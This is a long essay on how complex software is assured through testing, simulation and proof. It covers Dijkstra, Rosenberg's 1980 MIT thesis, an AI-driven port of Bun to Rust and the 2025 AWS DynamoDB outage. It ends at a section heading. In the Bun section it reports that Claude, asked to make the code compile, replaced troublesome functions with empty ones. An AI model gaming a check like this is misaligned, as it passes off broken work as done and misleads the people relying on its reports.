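# Incomprehensible computer systems and the limits of testing, simulation and proof

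## What it means to assure a computer system

Assurance is confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, justified by evidence that other people can check. It matters most for safety-critical systems, which can kill or injure people if they fail. Examples include flight controls, reactor protection, radiotherapy machines and pacemakers. All of these now contain software, and that software sometimes goes wrong. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) reports that, from 1990 to 2000, manufacturers recalled 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators because of faults in their software.

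People naturally have confidence in a system when somebody knows how it works and can explain why it will not fail. Large computer systems tend to gain parts and connections over the years until no person or team knows the whole, yet people go on relying on them. Such a system is incomprehensible relative to a purpose, in that the people who rely on it, run it or change it cannot explain or predict it well enough for what they need to do. A clerk may understand a payments program well enough to operate it even if the programmer who has to change it does not understand it well enough to do so.

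Engineers usually keep a system comprehensible through functional decomposition, dividing it into parts that each have a stated job, so that a person can understand one part without the others. This works as long as the parts affect each other only through their stated jobs, but in big programs they often affect each other in other ways. Brooks (1986) observed in *Essence and Accidents of Software Engineering* that the elements of a program mostly interact in nonlinear ways, so complexity grows faster than size. When engineers can't understand a system, they can still gain confidence in it from testing, simulation and formal proof. How far these can substitute for understanding is disputed.

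### How software differs from a bridge

Program text does not age, so engineers cannot estimate when it will fail by studying wear and corrosion, as they can for an engine or a bridge. Any fault in it is a design fault, present since that version was written, and has no effect until an input triggers it.

Software failures involve chance, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next turn up. Failures therefore occur at random, and it makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software. Some of these rates are tiny. Littlewood cites a 1984 analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, which found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

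The other big difference between physical systems and programs is continuity. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and thirty tonnes will also hold twenty. *Why is software so expensive?*, an essay for hardware designers by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, makes the comparison with electronics. An old-fashioned circuit designer would vary the supply voltage by ten percent, try a handful of conditions and conclude that the circuit worked over the whole range. This was justified because small changes in the conditions produced small changes in the behaviour. The same reasoning doesn't work for programs, where a small change in the conditions can produce a large change in behaviour.

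A correct result on one input may be no evidence that a program works on even the closest other input. For example, a function might average two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, rounding down. If the machine stores both numbers and their sum in 32 bits each, each value can range from 0 to 4,294,967,295. Given 2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647, the function returns the correct answer, because the sum is exactly the largest value that fits. If the second number is one higher, the sum no longer fits, the stored value rolls over to zero, and the function returns 0 instead of 2,147,483,648.

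Evidence about one part of a program also does not carry over to the next part, as it would between identical beams in a building. Brooks pointed out that programmers merge similar parts into one, so the parts that remain are all different. He also noted that all successful software gets changed, because users push it into new cases and it outlives the machines it was written for. Each change can introduce new faults. Littlewood's conservative advice for critical systems is to treat a program after every repair as a new program, and to count only the failure-free running since then.

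### Right according to what?

An answer can only be correct relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the system must do. The specification for the averaging function might be to return half the sum of the two inputs, rounded down. A tester also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether a particular output is right. Here the oracle could be a second program that does the same sum with 64 bits to spare. For many programs an oracle is hard to find, since people often write a program because they have no other way to get the answer.

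Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification and the system suit the real need. NASA's *Software Assurance Definitions* (2009) describes the difference as having "built it right" versus having "built the right thing". But NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) gives two senses of validation. One is whether the system satisfies its specified requirements, which most people would call verification.

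The distinction matters because a system can pass one check and fail the other. Jackson's example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software had to stop the pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air, and the written requirement was to disable reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned and its wheels did not turn, so the software disabled reverse thrust and the aircraft overran the runway. In this account, which Jackson says is simplified, the program met its specification.

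A system's operational profile is the range of situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. The averaging function will never fail if it only receives people's ages, but it will fail about half the time if it receives pairs drawn evenly from all the 32-bit numbers. The code is identical in both cases, so we can't say how reliable a program is without knowing its operational profile. Littlewood writes that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that nobody could (as of 2000) test a program in one environment and use the statistical models to predict its reliability in a different one.

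### Testing, simulation and proof

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Its main strength is that it exercises the real system, including the actual processor and any libraries people have forgotten about. A tester assumes that the oracle, the means of judging the outputs, is right and that the inputs tried represent those not tried. If the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, statistics can justify the second assumption, and a long run of passes supports an estimate of the failure rate. The number of tests needed rises steeply as the failure rate to be demonstrated gets smaller. Faults that depend on timing are also hard to find by testing. Dijkstra retells a story he had heard about a two-processor computer whose designers had added a fast buffer memory. The machine went wrong when both processors worked on the same word at the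 same moment, but it ran for a few months before a breakdown exposed the mistake.

Simulation replaces part of the world, or part of the system, with a model. Engineers can then stage events too rare or dangerous to arrange for real, and repeat them as often as they like. They assume that the simulation is faithful, meaning that it closely reproduces the features of the world on which the system's behaviour depends. The Warsaw software would have passed every time in a simulator where wheels always turned on touchdown. Fidelity is easier to achieve in some fields than in others. Littlewood names aircraft and nuclear power as industries that have long simulated operation accurately, and cites the extensive statistical testing of the protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

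A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by machine, that a model of a system has a stated property for every input covered. It involves no sampling, so discontinuity is no obstacle, but the model may differ from the running program. The averaging function can be proved correct in one line over the ordinary whole numbers, but the program still returns 0 on the inputs above. When people raised this objection to his own proofs, Dijkstra (1970) answered in *Notes on Structured Programming* that the prover should list the properties the machine must have and reason from those. For a short division program he had proved correct, the only property listed was exact whole-number arithmetic from zero up to twice the number being divided. A proof's trusted base is everything it takes as right without proving it, including the arithmetic, the compiler and the proof checker. Brooks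 also cautioned that proofs can contain mistakes, and that even a perfect proof establishes only that the program meets its specification. He considered arriving at a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of the work.

In practice, engineers combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends a similar argument, called a dependability case, based on the system's properties and assumptions about its environment. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth of the cost of building it, so that outsiders can check it in practice.

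### Trying every input

Testing the averaging function on every possible input would avoid the problem of sampling, but it would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. The function takes two 32-bit numbers, so it has 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

A thousand computers working in parallel would finish in seven months. But a third 32-bit input multiplies the work by 4.3 billion, and the single machine would then need about 2.5 trillion years. Most real programs are even harder to test exhaustively because they have memory. Their output depends on earlier inputs, so a tester would have to try every sequence of inputs.

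Dijkstra's original version of this calculation concerned the circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in a computer at his university. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so performing all 2⁵⁴ possible ones would have taken over 10,000 years. Faster hardware, at a billion multiplications a second, could do them all in about seven months, but this hardly weakens his argument. He observed that the multiplier would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its whole life, yet its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which few they would ask for.

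From this he drew his well-known conclusion that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He said much the same at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, just after the American computer scientist Alan Perlis suggested that a number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the problem. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) contains the conference proceedings.

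Dijkstra presented the remark as a corollary of an argument about black boxes, mechanisms that an examiner judges only from outside, though people quote it as a verdict on testing in general. As a claim about black boxes it is right, because passing a sample of tests cannot establish that a large discontinuous system is correct. But "never" is too strong for small programs. A function of one 32-bit number has only 4.3 billion possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, checking them all against a sound oracle would take a little over four seconds and would show that the function meets its specification.

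Reading the code also changes what testing can establish. The code of the averaging function shows that it fails only when the sum is too big to fit, so its inputs fall into two classes. One test from each class, plus an argument that all inputs in a class behave alike, is enough to show whether the function is correct. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes this as using tests to complete a proof. Dijkstra described the same approach in his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, and hoped that reasoning would eventually reduce the number of necessary test cases to zero. His remark about bugs does not support that much bolder claim. The newsletter essay argues nearly the opposite, that testing is more robust because a little testing may find a real bug, while a little proof often yields nothing. In its example, after a faulty function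 was repaired, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, reported a different error that could not occur.

The remark is also about correctness, whereas people deciding whether to use a system often need only a failure rate. The Sizewell B protection software was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, a level at which statistical testing is feasible. Such testing is not feasible for flight-critical functions, where the usual figure is one failure in a billion hours. Ultra-high reliability means a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour. The National Research Council concluded that testing alone will rarely provide enough evidence for high levels of dependability and must be supported by analysis.

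### Two senses of "evolved"

Writers on incomprehensible systems often say that such systems have evolved. The word covers two quite different histories.

Some systems evolve as many people change them over many years, and no one knows the whole design. Brooks had this in mind when he wrote that successful software always gets changed, and he even urged programmers to grow their systems piece by piece, with nature as the model. But someone wrote each piece for a reason, even if nobody recorded it, so the parts generally still serve a purpose.

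Other systems evolve by search, in which an automatic process produces variations and keeps those that score well. A genetic algorithm breeds candidate designs from the best of the previous batch. Training a neural network is a search in a looser sense, since it adjusts many numbers in whatever direction improves the score. Nobody chose the individual parts, and the system may not divide into parts with distinct functions. The score serves as the specification, so the search does not select for any requirement that the designers left out of it.

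Old hand-written systems and trained networks are hard to understand in different ways, and treating them as the same leads to bad arguments. Engineers who investigate a failure in an old operating system can usually hope to find a particular change and the purpose behind it, but in a trained network they may find only numbers. Managing an operating system that nobody fully understands therefore doesn't show that we will manage a trained network that nobody understands. Nor does the opacity of a trained network prove that a large hand-written program is beyond analysis. Many modern systems present both difficulties because they contain trained components within decades of accumulated code.

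So the label "evolved", like "tested" or "proved", is of very little use unless we also know what people knew about the particular system, how they knew it, and what they did not know.

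## The 1980 MIT thesis on incomprehensible computer systems

In her master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Ronni Rosenberg (1980) argued that people have to trust large computer systems because they cannot understand them, and that they often have no good grounds for doing so. Her supervisor was Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, and later became one of the best-known critics of his own field. The thesis relies much more on quotations from philosophers and sociologists than on measurements of programs. Some steps in its argument are much stronger than others.

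### From many authors to none

Rosenberg, too, held that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and why. Her example was an airline reservation system that is perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but opaque to the analysts who try to modify it.

She also counted the people who design, maintain and use the programs as part of the system. A program could therefore be readable line by line even if nobody could explain how it related to the original problem. When Bank of America computerised its operations in the late 1960s, the designers found that no organised set of rules covered all of banking. Staff had handled anything unusual informally, often case by case. The designers had to establish rules, which changed the banking they had set out to automate.

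In her account, ordinary commercial pressure makes large systems opaque even to their own programmers. Programmers fix urgent faults with clever patches, because users want the system running again and managers want to keep costs down. They may learn from a difficult bug how they should have organised the program, but by then reorganising it costs too much. Once the system works, many of its builders move on to other projects, and a different team handles later problems. Eventually, so many people have changed the program over so many years that nobody counts as its author.

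The users can't easily check the results either, since a manager who redid all the computer's work by hand would have no use for the computer. They come to accept its output, and eventually they can't go back to the older way of working. She argued that responsibility then disappears as well. She quoted a 1972 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves nobody to argue with. She also cited Howard Thompson, a writer on business systems who proposed in 1966 that the machine should be responsible for its share of the decisions, and asked what that could possibly mean.

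This last step is the weakest. Even if nobody counts as the author of a system, somebody decided to install it and somebody keeps it running. An airline is responsible for its aircraft even though nobody there could design one. Rosenberg did not really deny this, since she described people as abdicating responsibility, which they can only do if they have it. But she had a good practical point, because if nobody can find out why a system refused a loan, the bank may accept the blame and still be unable to give the customer a reason.

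### Hoping instead of knowing

Much of this argument had appeared in Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He wrote that when computer systems outgrow their users' understanding and become indispensable, decisions come to be based on rules that nobody knows. He added that the rules become immune to change, because any substantial modification might wreck the system and nobody could then restore it, so the system can only grow. Rosenberg repeated this second point in nearly the same words.

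Both of them quoted a passage by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research at MIT. The passage comes from an essay with a very different purpose, *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, in which Minsky (1967) attacked the belief that a computer can only do what somebody has precisely told it to do. He thought a programmer with a vague idea could write a program that explored a range of acceptable answers, and could improve it by adding pieces of advice.

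One of his examples is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. Warren Teitelman, who had developed a programming language called PILOT, wrote a program to search for a safe series of crossings, but the missionaries got eaten. He then typed in a rule telling the part of the program that measured progress to reject certain positions: those with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first. (With three of each, any imbalance on one bank leaves missionaries outnumbered on one side or the other.)

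Minsky pointed out that a person could add this rule without knowing much about how the progress measure worked, or even where it was in the program. But another change might make the program skip the progress measure in some situations, and a missionary would get eaten anyway. The programmer could then work out what the program was doing, or just add another rule. As such patches pile up, he wrote, the programmer can no longer predict what will happen and "begins to hope instead of know". He expected this to get worse as several people at separate terminals added advice to the same program, each testing it on different examples. The program would become more effective, but none of them would understand all of it.

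Minsky was describing large heuristic programs, which are research programs built from rules of thumb, and he said the problem already existed in "some big programs". Rosenberg applied Minsky's description to virtually all large computer systems, including commercial ones. Rosenberg offered little evidence for this beyond conversations with computer scientists, many of whom named large operating systems as their favourite example.

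### Why MACSYMA was different

Rosenberg allowed an important exception, which she took from a 1979 lecture by Weizenbaum, who said that even huge systems need not be incomprehensible if they are models of very robust theories. One of her examples was MACSYMA, an enormous program developed at MIT that did algebra and calculus with symbols instead of numbers. She considered it comprehensible because it implemented a mathematical theory that was well defined, undisputed and unlikely to change much. A user who knew the theory could tell when the program had gone wrong. Her other example was DENDRAL, which implemented a theory of mass spectrometry, a method of analysing chemicals.

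For example, suppose a user asks for the integral of x cos x and the program returns x sin x + cos x. The user can check this answer by differentiating it, without knowing how the program found it. The derivative is sin x + x cos x − sin x, which simplifies to x cos x, so the answer is right.

The exception has several limits. It applies more to the people who use MACSYMA than to those who maintain it. Rosenberg warned that the code behind a good theory may still be largely incomprehensible, so changing it could make the system less reliable. Somebody also has to establish that the program implements the theory. She suggested extensive worst-case tests, which she thought would establish confidence "at least partially". Finally, the example above works because differentiating is easier than integrating. Weather forecasting also has a robust physical theory, but a forecaster cannot check tomorrow's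 forecast against the equations without redoing most of the calculation.

Most large systems lack even this. For them, as Rosenberg put it, "the system itself is the theory of its use". Anyone who doubts the output of such a system can compare it only with the patchwork that produced it.

### What proof and good style could repair

The last chapter of the thesis considers remedies, beginning with program verification, by which Rosenberg meant mathematical proof that a program does its intended task. The most widespread method in 1980 was to attach assertions to key points in the program, each stating what should be true whenever the program reaches that point. The prover then shows that if one assertion holds, the next does too. Every loop needs at least one assertion inside it, so that a finite number of short proofs can cover any number of passes through the loop.

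Minsky's essay contains a suitable program, which finds the square root of X by starting with the guess R = 1 and repeatedly replacing R with the average of R and X/R. On each pass it calculates V = X − R², and it stops when V is between −0.001 and 0.001. The assertion to attach at the exit is |X − R²| ≤ 0.001. Ignoring rounding errors, the proof is immediate because the program checks this condition before it leaves the loop.

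This establishes partial correctness, which means that R is accurate enough if the program finishes. Showing that it finishes requires a separate proof. If X is −4, the program never finishes, because R² cannot be negative and so V can't rise above −4.

The revised version of the essay also has a mistake in the last line of the program, which prints V instead of R. If X is 9, the program finds an R of about 3.0001, which is a good answer, but then prints roughly −0.0006. The proof about R is still valid. A prover would find the mistake only if the specification covered the printed number.

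Rosenberg gave the same warning about specifications that Brooks would give in 1986, and added that programmers and customers keep changing the specification during a project, so a proof can soon be out of date. She thought verification could remove programming mistakes, and that attempting even an informal proof would reveal serious misunderstandings. But she denied that verification could show whether people ought to depend on the system.

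Many of her other objections were about the provers of 1980, which dealt with small programs in restricted languages on idealised machines and could not satisfactorily handle parallel processes or numbers too large for the machine. These objections are dated now that people have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating-system kernel. Her worry about whether to believe the proofs has dated less. She took it from Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, taught, reworked and used it. Nobody does this with a huge computer-generated proof about a particular program. She wrote that if the proof is harder to follow than the program, the verification system may only add another layer of incomprehensibility.

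She was more hopeful about combining formal proofs with informal ones, testing and the judgment of experienced programmers, since each might catch mistakes that the others missed. She also wanted engineers to accept stated limits of reliability and stop treating verified programs as perfect.

Rosenberg reached a similar verdict on structured programming, the practice of building programs from a few nested forms, such as loops and choices, instead of jumps from anywhere to anywhere. She accepted that it helped people read programs, but thought that an orderly program could still come out of a disorderly process of deciding what to build. Maintenance already took more than half of a typical data-processing budget, and sometimes as much as 80%, yet managers still measured productivity in lines of code. Some of the remedies she reported were office rules, such as refusing to patch a system between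 scheduled releases. These were sensible, but would not help with a system that had already become unintelligible.

### The evidence from program growth

Better evidence for her claim about growth came from Manny Lehman and Laszlo Belady, who studied successive releases of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, described their results in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The number of modules rose linearly from release to release, but the number affected by each release rose exponentially. Changes were spreading further through the program, as we would expect if the boundaries between its parts were breaking down.

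Lehman and Belady turned their findings into general laws. A program in use must keep changing or become less and less useful, and it becomes more complex as it changes unless somebody works to prevent this. Disorder therefore depends on how much money and effort go into preventing it. Weizenbaum and Rosenberg wrote as though a large system could only get bigger.

Brooks later explained why simplifying can only achieve so much. In *Essence and Accidents of Software Engineering*, he separated the accidental difficulties of programming, such as awkward languages and slow machines, from the essential complexity of the program's task. Better tools can reduce the accidental part. But a physicist can hope that nature has simple laws, whereas a programmer has to follow arbitrary rules set by many people and institutions. This explains quite well why MACSYMA is so unusual. Integration has a compact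 theory, while a payroll program has to follow tax law, union agreements and promises the company made years ago.

### Understanding a system through its interfaces

A system's complexity can be essential without anyone having to understand all of it at once. In 1972 David Parnas, later known for his objections to missile-defence software, proposed that each module should hide one design decision that might change. His example was a program that makes an index by rotating the words of each line and sorting the results. If programmers divide it by processing step, into input, rotation, sorting and output, nearly every module depends on how the lines are stored, and a change in the storage affects all of those modules. If one module handles storage and the others request lines from it, the change affects only that module. The other programmers need to know its interface, meaning the requests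 it accepts and what it guarantees in response.

Herbert Simon had given a more general version of the argument in a 1962 essay, *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run only the overall behaviour of the other parts affects it. For example, someone can predict how heat will spread within a well-insulated room without tracking the temperature of every corner of the house.

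Rosenberg knew of this approach. She described a lecture by Butler Lampson of Xerox, who wanted more attention to interfaces and the hierarchy of programs, and she objected that he left out everything but the code. Her objection is true but does not answer him, because interfaces do let people work safely on programs that they could never read in full. The stronger objection is that an interface summarises what a module does when it works, and may omit timing, memory use or what happens after a failure. A particular system may also not be nearly decomposable, and the spreading changes in OS/360 suggest that a system can lose this property.

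Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, took a stricter position in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995). He wrote that if no single person understands a system in significant detail, it should probably not be built. His example was Oberon, an operating system and compiler that he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote largely by themselves. Oberon shows that some of the bulk of ordinary software is avoidable. As a general rule, though, Wirth's standard would exclude much software that people depend on, and it requires more understanding than most purposes need.

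A clerk selling tickets needs to know what the commands do. A customer who disputes a charge needs the rule behind it and the data that the company used. A programmer replacing one module needs its interface and a way to find out whether other modules rely on behaviour that the interface does not specify. But questions about the whole system, such as whether any combination of events could make it kill somebody, may require understanding all of it. Even then, good design can reduce how much engineers need to understand. If a small separate device will always shut down a reactor, and the rest of the software cannot interfere with it, engineers can justify confidence in the shutdown without understanding the rest.

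### Porting Bun with AI

AI can now produce code much faster than anyone can read it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month, and the program he translated had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Programmers must release memory by hand in Zig, and Sumner was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many memory-management mistakes automatically. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account of Claude is not independent.

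Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. The final change added just over a million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 35 days to read them, and would probably not notice much at that speed. Sumner put the cost at around $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

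Several safeguards took the place of a full reading of the code. Bun's large existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version unchanged. On one version of Linux it made 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. For each copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others reviewed its work. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Rust's compiler also caught many errors, about 16,000 at one stage. Sumner himself read the guide to the translation, monitored the process and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it. One such fault arose when Claude, asked to make everything compile, replaced troublesome functions with empty ones.

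One bug that the reviewers caught would be hard to spot from the library's interface alone. The new code passed a communication channel to the library to be closed, and Rust then released the channel's memory, as it normally should. But the library does not finish closing a channel immediately, so it would have gone on using the released memory and then released it again. The code compiled, and would look fine to anyone who knew only that the library function closed channels.

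The checks also missed 19 known regressions (faults that the translation introduced), which Sumner reported and which have all since been fixed. In one, Claude had set a size to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and left a comment marking the value as temporary. Bun could then handle only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects hit the limit. A careful human reader might well have noticed the problem from that comment. The reviewers and writers were copies of the same model, so keeping them apart would not remove any blind spot they shared.

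Sumner claimed that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new code, because the translation follows it so closely. This is plausible in general, but his own list of regressions shows where it fails. Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. An assertion, for example, is a check on the programmer's assumptions. In Zig, an instruction inside an assertion always runs, but with the Rust equivalent that Claude chose, the compiler leaves the whole assertion out of the version that users receive. One of these assertions contained a step needed for reloading web pages during development, so reloading worked in the programmers' debugging version but sometimes broke for users.

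The result seems to have been good. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code, its programming tool, in June. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices (Willison 2026). This is evidence that the port works well enough for ordinary use, but it provides little information about rare failures.

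The port is also evidence against the idea that large systems are immune to change. Sumner wrote that until very recently, a project like Bun practically couldn't change its language, because a rewrite would have stopped other work for a year. Faster translation removed that obstacle. Although Sumner read only part of the port, it has a clearer owner than the authorless systems that worried Rosenberg, because he decided to merge it and published its faults under his own name.

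But a port is an unusually easy case. The old program served as a detailed specification, much as calculus did for users of MACSYMA, and its tests were ready before the work began. The translation preserved at least one of the old program's mistakes. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, recalled that Sumner, the old program's author, used to jump into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, learning a lot but producing mediocre engineering. Even so, reviewers could compare the translation with the old program. When AI writes a new program from scratch, there is no earlier version, and somebody still has to decide what the program should do before reviewers can judge whether it works correctly.

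## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Rosenberg had little evidence about large commercial systems. A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers and software to other companies, is a better test of her claim because AWS has strong engineers and published a detailed account. Late on 19 October 2025, automatic processes deleted the network address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in northern Virginia. Uptime Institute's *AWS outage* (2025) lists Snapchat, Venmo and Robinhood among the platforms that failed or slowed, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds Zoom, Ticketmaster and some smart mattresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the disruption from 11:48 PM Pacific time to 2:20 PM the next day, about fourteen and a half hours.

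### How DynamoDB lost its address

Programs find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers (machines that distribute incoming requests) in each region, so its DNS records change constantly. AWS automated the changes with two programs. The Planner periodically writes a plan listing the load balancers and the share of traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate zones, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

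Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates DynamoDB's addresses one by one, locking each so that no other Enactor can change it at the same time. The Enactor waits and tries again if another Enactor has the lock. After updating every address, it deletes plans much older than the one it applied.

Each procedure looks correct by itself. But the check is only useful if the Enactor installs the plan soon afterwards, and the clean-up is only safe if no very old plan is in use. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published a machine-made transcript of a talk in which Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained how both assumptions failed. One Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, and its pauses between attempts put it far behind the others. With made-up plan numbers, the sequence was roughly this:

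| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force at the main address |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 110 is newer than 109 | | 109 |
| Waits for locks | Installs plan 145 | 145 |
| | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| Gets the lock and installs plan 110 | | 110 |
| | Deletes plan 110 | None |

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's main domain name in the region then got an empty answer and no error message.

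The next plan an Enactor installed should have repaired the damage, but every update failed. Howard explained that each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could go back to it. Installing the new plan and saving the pointer had to succeed together or not at all. With no plan in force, the code had nothing to save, so it couldn't install a new plan either, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

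The team identified the problem by 12:38 AM and restored the records by 2:25 AM, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. Hundreds of alarms had gone off, according to Howard, and the team needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. Many of their recovery tools also needed a working Enactor.

### Eleven more hours

Restoring the address did not end the outage. EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to look after the physical machines. The manager holds a temporary lease on each machine, which it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, and without it the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

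When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse".

A simplified example shows why waiting would not have helped. Suppose a manager handles ten requests a second, in order, and each request expires after a minute. If 6,000 arrive together, it completes 600 in the first minute and the other 5,400 expire. If their senders retry every minute, 5,400 new requests join the queue each minute while the manager clears only 600. Soon it is processing only expired requests. To recover, somebody has to empty the queue and let requests back in slowly.

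AWS's engineers eventually did much the same. The company wrote that the situation had "no established operational recovery procedure", so they tried several remedies, taking care not to make things worse. At 4:14 AM they began limiting new work and restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. Every machine had a lease by 5:28 AM. Recovering the leases took just over three hours, longer than it took to restore the address.

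Network Manager, which distributes network settings to new virtual servers, then developed a backlog. From 6:21 AM the settings arrived late, so some servers started without working connections. The health checks for AWS's load balancers sometimes switched back and forth between marking working equipment as faulty and healthy. This overloaded the health-checking system and triggered an automatic failover that took usable capacity out of service. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 AM. Network settings were arriving at normal speed by 10:36 AM, and EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after DynamoDB's address was restored. Some clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service, were unavailable until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

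Some dependencies were surprising. Redshift customers worldwide could not run queries with one type of login for about an hour and a half, because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. The website for support requests moved to another region, as planned. Its designers had set it to bypass an account-data system if requests to that system failed, but the system returned invalid answers, which locked legitimate customers out.

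### What Amazon already checked

AWS had been using mathematical methods to find this sort of bug since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) describes its use of TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, in which many things happen at once. An engineer lists the variables in a design, the steps that can change them and the conditions that must always hold, called invariants. A program called a model checker then tries every possible order of the steps, usually for a small version of the system, and reports any sequence that breaks an invariant. As well as finding bugs, this can show that the model has none of this kind.

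By 2015, seven teams had applied TLA+ to ten large systems. Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's mechanisms for copying data and surviving failures, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also run long stress tests and written informal proofs. The TLA+ model checker still found a bug that could lose data, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Another team had a known bug and a fix its engineers had reviewed. The checker found the bug in seconds, then found that it could still occur after the fix.

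These results are good evidence that model checking catches rare orderings of events that reviews and tests miss. But they come from the engineers who promoted the method, and the article does not compare outages before and after AWS adopted it.

Ten years later, Brooker and Desai reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers had struggled to learn TLA+. For this reason, AWS had since 2019 been developing P, a language closer to ordinary programming. One team used P to check a redesign of the storage service S3 and removed several design bugs early. A tool called PObserve compares the logs of a running system with its P model.

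Deterministic simulation runs a distributed system in a single thread, on a simulator that controls timing, message order and every source of randomness. Testers can make a machine fail at a particular step, explore many orderings and repeat any failure exactly. Fault injection deliberately causes errors, pauses and machine failures in a test or live system. Amazon's online store ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Brooker and Desai did not report how many bugs either method found.

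Fault injection tests only the faults and timings that engineers choose. Simulation gives them much more control over the order of events, as long as the simulator behaves like the real network and machines. Model checking covers every order of events in the design but does not directly check the code. When engineers asked how they could know that the code matched the checked design, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". For a few critical components, AWS has also proved properties of the code itself.

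Congestive collapse is harder still, because it can happen without a logical error. Newcombe and colleagues described a slow server whose clients time out and try again, which slows it further, and wrote that they knew of no feasible way to predict such behaviour in a real system. Researchers now call this a metastable failure, one that continues after its original cause has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, a 2025 paper, describes a simulated server that normally receives 9.5 requests a second. A surge to 20 a second for 200 seconds fills its queue, which is still full ten minutes after the surge ends. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues wrote that testing cannot feasibly find these failures unless engineers first narrow the enormous range of conditions to try.

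Brooker and Desai reported that AWS has since turned to simulations of load and delay to study them. After the outage, AWS also promised new tests for the lease manager's recovery, so it could evidently test that state once it knew to do so.

### Modelling the race afterwards

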